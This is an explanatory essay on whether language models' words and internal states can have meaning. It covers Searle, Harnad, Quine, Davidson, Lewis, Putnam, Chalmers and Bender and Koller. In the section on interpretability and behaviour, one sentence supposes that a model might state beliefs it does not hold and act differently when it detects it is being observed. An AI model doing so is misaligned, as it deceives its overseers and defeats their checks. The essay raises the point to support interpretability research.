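# The grounding problem for language-using AI: can an artificial agent's representations have a meaning that others can learn?

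## What is the grounding problem for an AI that uses language?

The grounding problem is to explain how a system's words and internal states come to be about anything outside the system. Philosophers and cognitive scientists first raised it about the rule-following computer programs of the 1970s and 1980s. It has come up again with language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn to use language by predicting text.

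Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France, and it answers "Paris". The reader thinks of a city on the Seine. If she lives there, she can go and look at it. If she has never left Ohio, she still learned the name from people who learned it from others, and someone earlier in that chain had been there. The chatbot produced the word by multiplying and adding numbers. Does anything connect the "Paris" in its answer to the city, or does the connection depend entirely on the reader?

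### How a language model works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Before text reaches the network, software splits it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. The fragments need not match meaningful parts of a word. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, give the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 received as "met", "aph" and "ysics".

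Each token then becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training moves these points until words that appear in similar contexts lie close together, so "age" ends up near "epoch" and far from "coffee". Directions in the space can matter too. In an earlier kind of word-vector system, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a point close to "queen". The linguist J. R. Firth expressed the underlying idea in 1957, before the technology existed: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

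If each word had only one fixed vector, "bank" would have the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place that holds money. The transformer, the design that most current language models use, avoids this with a mechanism called attention, which updates each token's vector at every layer with a weighted mix of information from other tokens in the passage. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for example, the vector for "it" can take in information from "class". If anything inside a language model stands for Paris, it is some pattern in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text.

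The final layer yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

During pretraining, the main phase of training, an algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next in a document and adjusts the weights to make that token a little more probable. The training text often runs to trillions of words. The finished model writes by picking a probable token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. "Paris" scores highly after the question about France because of where the word occurs in the training text, and nothing in pretraining checks the prediction against the country itself.

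A pretrained model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further on examples of good replies and on human rankings of its outputs. This gives facts about the world a small influence on the model. A person who marks down "Lyon" as the capital of France is relying on a fact about France, not only on which words usually follow others in print. Many current models also take in images, search the web and run code, and some robot controllers learn from pictures and movements together, so text-only models are no longer typical. They are still the ones to consider first, because they seem the least likely to have a connection to the world.

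Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model's words mean nothing to it because it only predicts the next token. This argument leaves out the model's later training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A network that learned to predict text may have picked up other abilities because they help with prediction, and researchers have to examine its internals to find out which. The two classic arguments against meaning in machines avoid this mistake because they are about what handling symbols could ever achieve, however well a system does it.

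### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people answer that he didn't, and Schank's program could give answers of this sort using stored information about restaurants.

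Searle imagines doing the program's job by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching characters across the batches by shape alone and for choosing which characters to hand back. They call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the characters he hands back "answers", and the English rules "the program". Eventually he follows the rules so well, and the programmers write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He is doing everything the computer does, yet he still doesn't know that the story is about a hamburger. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because the program has syntax, meaning rules for handling shapes, but no semantics.

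The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored characters understands Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rule book, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Searle says he is somewhat embarrassed to have to reply at all, which seems overconfident. A part can have properties that the whole lacks, so something going on in the man might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle anticipates this and says that a Chinese-handling subsystem in the man would know only that one squiggle follows another. His opponents deny this, and the thought experiment gives them no new reason to accept it.

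The robot reply matters more for grounding. It holds that a computer's symbols would connect with things if the computer were put in a robot with a camera and arms. Searle responds by changing the Chinese room so that some of the characters coming in originate in a television camera and some of those he hands out drive motors. He doesn't know this, and sees only more Chinese characters. The same point applies to models that accept photographs, because a photograph also reaches the network as numbers.

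### Harnad's dictionary

Ten years later, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew a narrower problem from Searle's example. He defined a symbol system as a set of arbitrary marks, combined by explicit rules that depend only on the marks' shapes, which someone can systematically interpret as a whole as describing things. The meaning then comes from the interpreter, just as a book about horses is about horses because of the people who write and read it. Harnad called such meaning "parasitic" on meanings in human heads. The grounding problem is how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

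To show how hard this is, Harnad imagines a person trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. The task is very difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone who has to learn Chinese this way as a first language, with nothing to draw on, and that a purely symbolic program faces the same task.

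The circle of definitions breaks once enough words get their meaning in some other way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) assumes such a starting set of words and examines how large it must be for definitions to supply the rest. Harnad proposed that the starting words get their meaning through the senses. A creature that has learned from experience to pick out horses and stripes can attach a name to each. If it is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise its first zebra on sight, because "zebra" inherits the sensory connections of "horse" and "stripes".

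People often treat Searle's and Harnad's problems as the same. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) distinguishes Searle's challenge, which is to explain how a system could understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not, from Harnad's, which is to explain how the symbols could acquire meaning. Searle holds that no extra input, such as from a camera, will turn running a program into understanding. Harnad agrees that plugging a camera into a self-contained symbol processor trivialises the problem. But he thinks that a system built from sensory categories from the start would have symbols with a meaning of their own, so an engineer could hope to solve his problem.

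Strictly speaking, language models fall outside Harnad's definition, because he did not count neural networks as symbol systems. In his scheme, neural networks would link names to sensory input, but a text-only language model is a neural network with no sensory input to link. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) therefore restates the problem for vectors. A vector is less arbitrary than a symbol, since its numbers reflect how people use a word. But the numbers seem to reflect only the word's relations to other words, and the learner with the dictionary already had those. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad still holds that ChatGPT lacks direct sensorimotor grounding, though he admits surprise at how much it does without it. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against text-only models in 2020, using a thought experiment about an octopus that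 listens in on a telegraph cable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided on whether such models understand what they read and write.

### Form, meaning, reference, and whose meaning it is

Searle, in the room, has the shapes of the characters and the rules about their order, which together make up the form of the language. A Chinese reader of the same pages also knows what they mean. Whether someone who mastered enough form would thereby get some meaning is an open question, and the dictionary argument offers an intuition about it but doesn't prove an answer.

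Meaning also differs from reference, the relation between a word and the thing in the world it is about. "Paris" and "the capital of France" refer to the same city, yet a person can understand both expressions without knowing that they do. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" has a meaning even though it refers to nothing.

Philosophers distinguish derived, or extrinsic, meaning from original, or intrinsic, meaning. If ants wandering over sand happened to trace the letters P-A-R-I-S, the tracks would be about the city only because a passer-by could read them that way, so their meaning would be derived. A thought about Paris needs no reader, and its meaning is original. Spoken sentences fall somewhere between, and usage differs. Harnad treats marks on a page as having only derived meaning, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière call the sentences people utter intrinsically meaningful, because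 the meaning comes from the speaker's own mental states and not from an interpreter's.

On that second usage, a model's sentences would have a meaning of their own if the activations that produced them did. Any meaning in a photocopy comes from whoever wrote the original, but a language model mostly produces sentences that no one has written before, so their meaning can't be traced to a single author. If the activations have content of their own, a reader can understand every word and still be mistaken about what the model represented, whereas if all the meaning is lent, she can only misread the English.

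### Five things called grounding

Researchers disagree about whether language models have grounding partly because different fields use the word to mean different things. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings.

Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation, such as the name "Paris" or a street map of Paris, to the thing it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and movement within the same system, as when "football" is tied to the sight of a pitch, the sound of the ball and the movement of a kick. Relational grounding connects words to other words. A child who learns that bachelors are unmarried males has connected "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male" without having to meet one. Communicative grounding, also called conversational grounding, is what people do together to make sure they mean the same thing. If one person asks "Paris in France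 or Paris in Texas?", the other's reply lets both continue, confident that they mean the same place. Epistemic grounding connects language to a store of facts. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, took a patient's symptoms and searched its stored rules for blood infections that would fit them. A chatbot that consults a database before answering does something similar.

They argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question, because each of the other links leads to something whose own meaning still has to be explained. The word "football" may be linked to a stored image of a pitch, but the image is another representation, and someone still has to explain what makes it an image of a pitch. If it is an image of a pitch because it resembles one, then the resemblance does the grounding, not the link from word to image. Definitions lead to further words, databases to further entries,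 and a conversation to whatever the speakers' words already meant. They allow one exception, the word "and". Its meaning may consist entirely in the inferences it permits, so a model that learned those inferences from text might need no further grounding for it.

This argument works well against anyone who offers one of the other four as a complete solution, but the other four still matter. Two people who have seen and learned different things may connect the same word to the world differently, and, as Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves point out, they then need conversation to bring their uses into line. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) also defends the claim that language models can achieve reference without a camera or a body. Even if that claim is right, we would still have to ask how anyone else finds out what a model's states refer to, or comes to share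 that reference.

### The observer and the learner

An observer wants to know what an artificial agent means, while a learner wants to acquire a meaning that someone else already has. The observer has the agent's outputs, some knowledge of its training and surroundings, and perhaps access to its activations, and must decide which interpretation, if any, this evidence supports. The learner may be a child, a language model that has only text, or a person trying to learn a concept from a machine. The last case could arise if language models have concepts that humans lack. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that the contents of language models are partly or wholly alien, because their training rewarded different things from those that shaped human concepts. An observer might therefore establish that an activation tracks a definite feature of the world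 and still be unable to think with the concept herself, whereas a learner might use a word acceptably for years without being able to say what it picks out.

Neither of them is asking whether the machine is conscious, which is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Searle defines intentionality as the feature by which mental states are directed at things in the world. He excludes undirected anxiety, which a person may feel acutely although it is about nothing. A state can also be about something without being felt. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, and the brain uses their signals to guide what an animal does. Coelho Mollo and Millière count these cells' activity as representing edges. A neuroscientist can check this, and can identify errors when an optical illusion activates the cells where no edge exists, without taking a view on whether a cell has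 experiences. Harnad drew a similar distinction. He held that if a machine could discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols stood for, the symbols would have a meaning of their own, but this would not guarantee what he called subjective meaning.

Understanding, which was Searle's concern, is also a further question. Coelho Mollo and Millière think grounded internal states may be a crucial step towards it but are unlikely to be sufficient on their own.

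## Could an observer work out from scratch what an artificial agent means?

Philosophers studied the observer's problem for decades before there was a machine to try it on. They usually imagined an observer trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary, an interpreter or any shared customs. They asked how much the observer could work out from the remaining evidence, and they called the task "radical" translation or interpretation because it starts from the root. Their versions differ mainly in what the observer may look at. One allows only speech and its circumstances, another every physical fact about the speaker, and a recent one the full inner workings of a computer.

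### Quine's linguist and the rabbit

In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, he says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. But he doesn't yet know the words for yes and no. Suppose the replies he hears are "Evet" and "Yok". He can repeat the speaker's remarks back, and if the speaker usually answers "Evet", then "Evet" probably means yes.

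Quine called what the linguist is sampling "stimulus meaning". It consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to a sentence and those that would prompt dissent. A stimulation s prompts assent, in Quine's strict sense, if the speaker would dissent when asked after some other stimulation s′ and would then assent when asked again after s. The change of answer shows that s made the difference. By "stimulations" Quine meant patterns of light on the eye and their equivalents for the other senses, not objects such as rabbits, since a good enough fake rabbit would get the same answer. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be the set of inputs that make "yes" the likely reply to a question.

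Stimulus meanings rarely match exactly. The speaker may know of a fly that lives around rabbits, and say "Evet" on seeing the fly above some moving grass, when the linguist would see no reason to assent. Quine thought there was no principled way to separate what the speaker knows about the word from what he knows about rabbits. The method hardly works for a word like "bachelor", because the sight of a man prompts assent only in people who know something of his history.

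Even if the two stimulus meanings match perfectly, the linguist still doesn't know that "gavagai" refers to rabbits. It might refer to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, or to rabbit parts that are still attached, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and a rabbit part. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but first he has to decide which native expression means "is the same as". If he translates some expression that way, the answers may show that gavagais are rabbits, but the same answers would show that they are rabbit stages if he translated it as "is a stage of the same animal as".

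Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate: rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers say or would say, yet translate countless sentences in incompatible ways. He held that there is no fact about which manual is right, not only that the linguist can't find out. This is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the thesis as sceptical.

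Quine never produced two complete rival translation manuals, and he admitted that doing so would mean translating a whole language twice. A linguist would also object that people tend to have short words for whole animals and longer ones for their stages. Quine dismissed this assumption as a convenient habit of linguists, but it seems reasonable when applied to other humans, who have similar eyes and also hunt rabbits. It is much less reasonable for a system that learned from text and has never needed to hunt.

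### Davidson: start from what the speaker holds true

Donald Davidson, who developed Quine's project further, argued in 1965 that a learnable language must have a finite number of semantic primitives, which are expressions whose meanings do not follow from rules about other expressions. People understand sentences they have never encountered, and there is no longest sentence. If a language had infinitely many primitives, a learner could master any number of them and still face sentences that nothing she knew would help her understand. A theory that treated "believes that it is raining" and "believes that it is snowing" as two unrelated, indivisible verbs would not meet this requirement, because it would need a new verb for every possible belief.

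The observer therefore needs a theory that works out the meaning of any sentence from a finite stock of words and rules, not just a list of translated sentences. This doesn't settle whether the speaker must have such a theory inside her. *Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) argues that Davidson had not shown that we need one to explain how people learn a language or produce new sentences. Language models give this objection some force. A model's finite set of weights can handle an unlimited range of sentences, but this finite basis need not resemble a vocabulary and a grammar.

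In 1973 Davidson described how an observer could test such a theory. In his example, a speaker named Kurt holds "Es regnet" true at noon on Saturday, when it is raining near him. Enough cases like this support the claim that "Es regnet" is true, when someone says it, if and only if it is raining near that person. The interpreter looks for a finite theory that yields a statement of this form for every sentence in the language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* calls this an empirical theory, one that people build to explain the speakers they meet, whether in remote places or in everyday life.

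If Kurt holds "Es regnet" true on a dry day, he may be mistaken about the weather, or the sentence may not mean what the interpreter thought. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, explains that the interpreter can't work out what Kurt means without knowing what he believes, or the reverse. Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that Kurt is consistent and mostly right by her own standards, and works out the meanings on that basis. Once most of the theory is in place, she can identify particular mistakes.

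Davidson thought that an interpreter has to apply the principle of charity, because without a background of mostly true beliefs there would be no reason to treat the noises as speech. *Charity Goes Deep* (Avramides, 2025) defends the view that the principle is not optional. The book *Donald Davidson* accepts his approach to meaning through truth but argues that the project of radical interpretation fails.

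Davidson assumed that an interpreter can tell that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. This is plausible for people, since they assert things and act on them, but it is less clear for a language model. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every continuation, and "cheese" may well be a likely ending for "The Moon is made of" because people so often write it as a joke. A high probability therefore doesn't show that the model holds the sentence true. Later training makes assertion easier to recognise, but a chatbot may still be playing a character or repeating what it was instructed to say. The observer has to find something in the machine that corresponds to holding true before she can apply the principle of charity.

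### Lewis: start from all the physical facts

In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the mass and charge of each particle in his body, his whole physical history and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts, the observer must work out what Karl believes and desires as we would put it, the same beliefs and desires as Karl would put it, and what his sentences mean. Lewis uses this all-knowing observer to ask how far the physical facts settle the other facts, not to propose a research method.

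To get from the physical facts to Karl's mind, we need principles that link the two, and Lewis proposed six. Under the first, an improved version of Charity, we should interpret Karl as believing what we would have believed given his evidence and training, mistakes included. Under the Rationalization Principle, his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, he should have attitudes that make raising it a good idea. Truthfulness links attitudes to language. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should expect the same of others. Under Generativity, the theory of his language should be finite and reasonably simple, a requirement much like Davidson's. Under the Manifestation Principle, his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. Under the Triangle Principle, they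 should be the same beliefs whether we state them in his language or in ours.

The improved version of charity suits a language model fairly well. Suppose a model's training text ended before an election, and it names the previous president as the current one. Lewis's interpreter would consider the evidence the model had and attribute an understandable error to it. A cruder interpreter, who wanted the model's statement to come out true, might conclude that it uses "president" in an odd sense.

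Lewis's order of work suits a pure text model less well. He preferred to settle a speaker's beliefs and desires first, from everything the speaker does, and only then interpret the speaker's language. He suspected that Davidson's narrower problem might have many different solutions because it neglects what people do apart from talking. A model that only writes has no other behavior to interpret. Lewis's method would have more evidence to use with an agent that books tickets or edits files.

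Lewis took the six principles from common sense about persons, and he deliberately excluded specialist science because he thought it would change the subject. He allowed that Karl might turn out to have no beliefs, desires or meanings. Common sense is based on little experience with artificial agents, so an observer who finds that nothing fits the six principles won't know whether the machine has no beliefs or whether she needs different principles. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had stated the problem too individualistically, and he brought in others of Karl's kind. It isn't obvious whether a machine's kind would be the other running copies of the same model, the models from the same developer, or language models in general.

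Lewis accepted some indeterminacy. He granted that the meanings of whole sentences don't fix the meanings of the words in them, and that when no interpretation fits perfectly, several compromises may be equally good. But he refused to accept that two interpretations could both fit all the constraints perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes, desires or says. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a statement of faith, and it has the awkward result that no such proof could count against his view.

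### Swapping the referents

In 1981, Hilary Putnam popularized an exact demonstration of Lewis's first concession. He gave a method for constructing the rival translation manuals that Quine had described only in general terms.

Take a language with three names, "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome", and one predicate, "is in France". On the usual interpretation, each name refers to the city of that name, and the predicate is true of Paris and Lyon. Now let "Paris" refer to Rome, "Lyon" to Paris and "Rome" to Lyon. If nothing else changed, "Paris is in France" would become false, so we apply the same swap to the predicate, making it true of Rome and Paris.

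| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Swapped interpretation | Truth value on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Paris is one of {Paris, Lyon} | Rome is one of {Rome, Paris} | True |
| "Lyon is in France" | Lyon is one of {Paris, Lyon} | Paris is one of {Rome, Paris} | True |
| "Rome is in France" | Rome is one of {Paris, Lyon} | Lyon is one of {Rome, Paris} | False |

The trick works for any number of names and predicates. Let π be a permutation, a rule that sends each object to an object so that no two go to the same place and none is left out. If a name n referred to I(n) and a predicate F was true of the set I(F), let n now refer to π(I(n)) and let F be true of the set π[I(F)], which contains the image of everything in the old set. Then

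I(n) ∈ I(F) if and only if π(I(n)) ∈ π[I(F)]

so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences with "and", "or" and "not" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Everything" and "something" cause no trouble, since the permutation neither adds nor loses any objects.

Facts about what might have been do not expose the swap. Suppose Lyon had joined Italy. The usual predicate would be true only of Paris, the adjusted one would be true only of Rome, and "Lyon is in France" would be false on both interpretations. The two interpretations agree on every sentence in every possible situation, so they assign each sentence the same truth conditions. An observer who knew exactly when each of an agent's sentences would be true therefore could not work out what any single word referred to from that alone.

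Davidson accepted this because he treated reference as a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences, so any scheme that gave the right results would do. Such a scheme is enough for an observer who only needs to predict where a robot will go. If the robot wants the sentence "I am in Paris" to be true, its desire is satisfied in the same circumstances under both interpretations. But the observer still wouldn't know what any one of the robot's internal states is about.

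Most people first reply that reference is causal, so that "Paris" refers to Paris because people's use of the name goes back through letters, maps and travellers to that city and not to Rome. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that the word "causes" can be reinterpreted like the other words. Lewis, in *Putnam's Paradox*, objected that Putnam had misunderstood the proposal, which requires a correct interpretation to respect the causal links themselves, whether or not anyone has a sentence describing them. Lewis seems right, since a thermometer responds to heat without containing a theory of thermometers.

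The causal reply rules out Rome, but it doesn't settle Quine's case. Whenever a rabbit causes someone to say "Gavagai", a stage of the rabbit and some visible part of it are involved as well. Causal chains also have many links. The city is connected to a language model's use of "Paris" through the people who wrote about it, their documents and the tokens that reached the network. Requiring only a causal connection doesn't determine whether "Paris" refers to the city or to one of these later links.

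Lewis's own reply was that some things are more eligible than others to be a word's meaning, because they correspond to natural divisions in the world. Being a tiger is more natural than being an animal that looks like a tiger from a distance. In the example, the adjusted predicate applies to Rome whenever Paris is in France, to Paris whenever Lyon is in France, and to Lyon whenever Rome is in France. Nobody would think a speaker meant this if "is in France" were also a possible interpretation.

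Eligibility does not rule out every wrong interpretation, though. If an interpretation swaps only Paris and Lyon, the set of French cities stays the same. The predicate can keep its ordinary meaning, all three sentences keep their truth values, and the interpretation contains nothing unnatural. To rule it out, the observer needs more predicates, evidence of what the speaker would say if Lyon had joined Italy, or a causal link from each name to its city. So the two replies work better together than alone. They also assume that the observer can recognise which divisions are natural. If an artificial agent sorts things by features of text that no human reader notices, it is hard to say whether its categories are unnatural or only unfamiliar.

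### From physical facts to a log of thoughts

Lewis could treat his question as make-believe because nobody will ever have all the physical facts about Karl. The developers of a language model have something close to the equivalent facts about their system. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the resulting project computational interpretation. The observer starts with the system's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings, and tries to work out its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case, wanting it to be, or thinking it likely.

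To work out what an artificial agent means, an observer would need to know more than which concepts are active in it. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even with a complete proposition, the observer would still need to know the system's attitude toward it, because a system that expects an earthquake is very different from one that is trying to cause one.

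Chalmers proposes thought logging as a practical target. In thought logging, one system takes in the facts about another and writes out its attitudes as they change. In his chess example, the log records a goal of winning the game, a judgement with a probability of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, a new goal of making that move, and then the move. Lewis had suggested a similar format, with entries stating what Karl believes or desires, how strongly and when. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. Chalmers would restrict the log to attitudes active at the time, or to those that meet some search criterion. He would also like it to show the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanisms responsible for it.

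Chalmers is optimistic because philosophers have partial theories of what gives a mental state its content. Some explain content by the information a state carries, which depends on what normally causes it, and others by the state's use, meaning what it leads the system to do. Chalmers thinks neither kind is enough alone. Information works well for perception but poorly for concepts like addition or democracy, while use tends to leave several interpretations open. If someone completed the theory, an observer who also knew all the relevant facts about a machine could in principle work out its attitudes. The log therefore requires a full list of constraints, as Lewis's solution did, and nobody has one. Probes and other laboratory methods can already recover fragments, mostly belief-like states in narrow settings, but Chalmers expects the full project to take decades.

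Many people would object that machines have no beliefs to log, so Chalmers uses a broader notion, the generalised propositional attitude, which doesn't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is a sensible way to proceed, but it sets a much lower standard for having an attitude, and a log of such states wouldn't settle whether the machine believes anything in the way Karl does.

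### Does interpretation have to start from behaviour?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, think that researchers who start with a model's internal states are working at the wrong level. They criticise a common procedure in which researchers list criteria for belief, find an internal state that meets them and conclude that the model believes something. One such list requires that the states be mostly true, fit together, occur across different topics and guide what the system does.

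Their main counterexample is acceptance. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan everything around it, without believing it. Acceptance guides action, has to fit with the other things she accepts and may extend across many subjects, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same from one setting to the next, while acceptances shift with what is at stake. A chatbot instructed to speak for a shop may treat the shop's claims as true throughout a conversation. To find out whether it believes them, an observer would have to see what it does with them in other settings.

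Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intention. Researchers found that a model writing a rhyming couplet may settle on "hat" as its last word while "cat" still influences how the line develops. One philosopher took this as a sign that the model is not really committed to "hat". Friedman and Duede reply that people who have made up their minds also keep a backup plan and act in ways that leave it open. The internal finding fits both readings, and choosing between them would require a wider view of how the system pursues its goals.

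They draw support from a 2017 paper by John Krakauer and other neuroscientists, who complained that their field focused too much on circuits. The paper cites research on weakly electric fish, some of which adjust their electric fields when they meet to avoid jamming each other. Researchers had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that these broad signals resemble those from other fish, whereas prey produces narrow, local ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed.

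Friedman and Duede recommend studying language models by varying the conversation and observing what changes. An experimenter can alter the model's training or standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools and the amount of earlier conversation. In one study they cite, models stated a view on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then chose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted. This finding is useful to anyone deploying such a model, and it holds whether or not the models had beliefs.

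This is a good argument against reading beliefs off a single internal state, but it weakens Chalmers's position less than it may seem to. His evidence includes inputs and outputs, and anyone who has a model's weights can run it in as many settings as they like. Friedman and Duede say that work on internal mechanisms should continue, though it shouldn't be the largest part of the explanation. The remaining disagreement is mostly about where to begin. Behaviour is ambiguous too. Friedman and Duede concede that a model may not hold the beliefs it states, and that it might act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. In that case, more conversation of the same kind won't help much, but examining the model's internal states might.

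### What an open machine changes

If Quine's linguist could record, copy and reset a speaker's every internal state, he could ask "Gavagai?" after thousands of different scenes, starting from exactly the same state each time. Testing whether a scene prompted the speaker's answer, which requires good timing and a patient informant in the jungle, would become routine. He still couldn't try every possible scene, but he would no longer depend on the few that happened to occur. He could also see whether the speaker had produced two identical answers in different ways, which an observer limited to behaviour can't do directly.

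An observer could also remove the influence of some background knowledge. If a model says "rabbit" because of something earlier in the conversation, the observer can delete that part and ask again. What the model learned in training is harder to separate from what it means by the word. Quine held that even a perfect history of how a speaker came to use the word "rabbit" would not show where its meaning ended and general knowledge about rabbits began. If he was right, a complete record of the model's training would not show this either.

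The permutation argument still applies, almost unchanged, if the observer treats activations as further symbols to interpret. She can assign each activation a referent, swap all the referents and adjust the rest of the interpretation to fit, as with the names of the cities. The machine's causal connections to its surroundings can rule out many of these assignments, but a file of weights doesn't contain those surroundings. Putnam illustrated the role of surroundings with Twin Earth, an imagined planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is not H₂O. A person there could be just like one of us inside but mean something else by "water". Chalmers would either give the observer the relevant facts about the environment or have her use a description that doesn't depend on them, such as "the clear liquid around here".

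Few observers have full access to a model's internals. Researchers at Anthropic examined the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet in detail, but Chalmers notes that the exact size of its internal vectors is proprietary. Someone outside the company who wants to know what such a model means is closer to Quine's linguist than to Lewis's all-knowing observer.

Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs stated in our language, and assumed that our language could express them. Chalmers allows that an artificial system may represent propositions that no human sentence expresses, and suggests that a log might need new notation for them.

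## Can meaning be learned from text alone?

Quine's linguist could see the rabbit, but a text-only learner has only strings of words. It can't point at things, ask questions or check whether people talk about rain when it is raining. A language model is in this position during pretraining on text. Some researchers have argued that no learner could acquire meaning this way. Others have tried to settle the question with theorems, some of which support this view and some the opposite.

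### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) define a communicative intent as what a speaker is trying to achieve with an expression, such as getting someone to open a window. They define meaning as the relation between the form of a language and such intents, a set of pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression is recovering the intent from it. The expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across its uses, helps listeners do this. If a host says "Never ask two China trips to the same party", the conventional meaning of "China trip" is a journey, and the guest works out that the host means people who have just come back from one.

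In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to answer messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so the octopus sends that. A may well accept the reply, because she assumes that someone meant something by it and fills in the meaning herself. Later a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say, because helping her requires knowing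 what the words refer to.

Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. The training data contain expressions but not the intents behind them, so the system has no evidence about which intent goes with which expression. Similarly, they argue that if a model learned from all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program's inputs and outputs, it would be unfair to ask it to run a program.

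The definitions show that text differs from meaning, but not that text contains too little evidence about meaning. Astronomers receive only light from the stars, yet they know what stars are made of because a star's composition affects its light. People's intentions similarly affect what they write, and Bender and Koller themselves describe the messages on the cable as a projection of A's and B's intents. But astronomers could compare starlight with the light of heated elements in a laboratory, and the octopus has nothing comparable to check the messages against. How much anyone could recover from the messages depends on how much of the intents they preserve, which can't be settled by definition.

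The octopus also has much less to read than a language model. Two islanders may never mention bears in their chat, but the web has survival guides that do. Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". Its answers included seven, six and ten, and Bender and Koller argued that no pure language model could do the sum. Larger models trained in the same way soon did such sums easily. Bender and Koller were therefore wrong about where a lack of meaning would show up in behaviour, though they may still be right that the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is.

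### Checks that programmers leave in their code

Code on the web contains some evidence about what programs do. Programmers write checks called assertions, such as "assert x == 3" after the line "x = 3", and most of these checks succeed. A learner who sees enough of them might work out what the equals sign does to x. English has similar sentences, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns", which states that two descriptions refer to the same animal. Bender and Koller accepted that assertions could help, but considered them a partial form of grounding that a learner could use only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them.

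In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a perfect learner could acquire from an unlimited number of assertions. Their analysis depends on three definitions.

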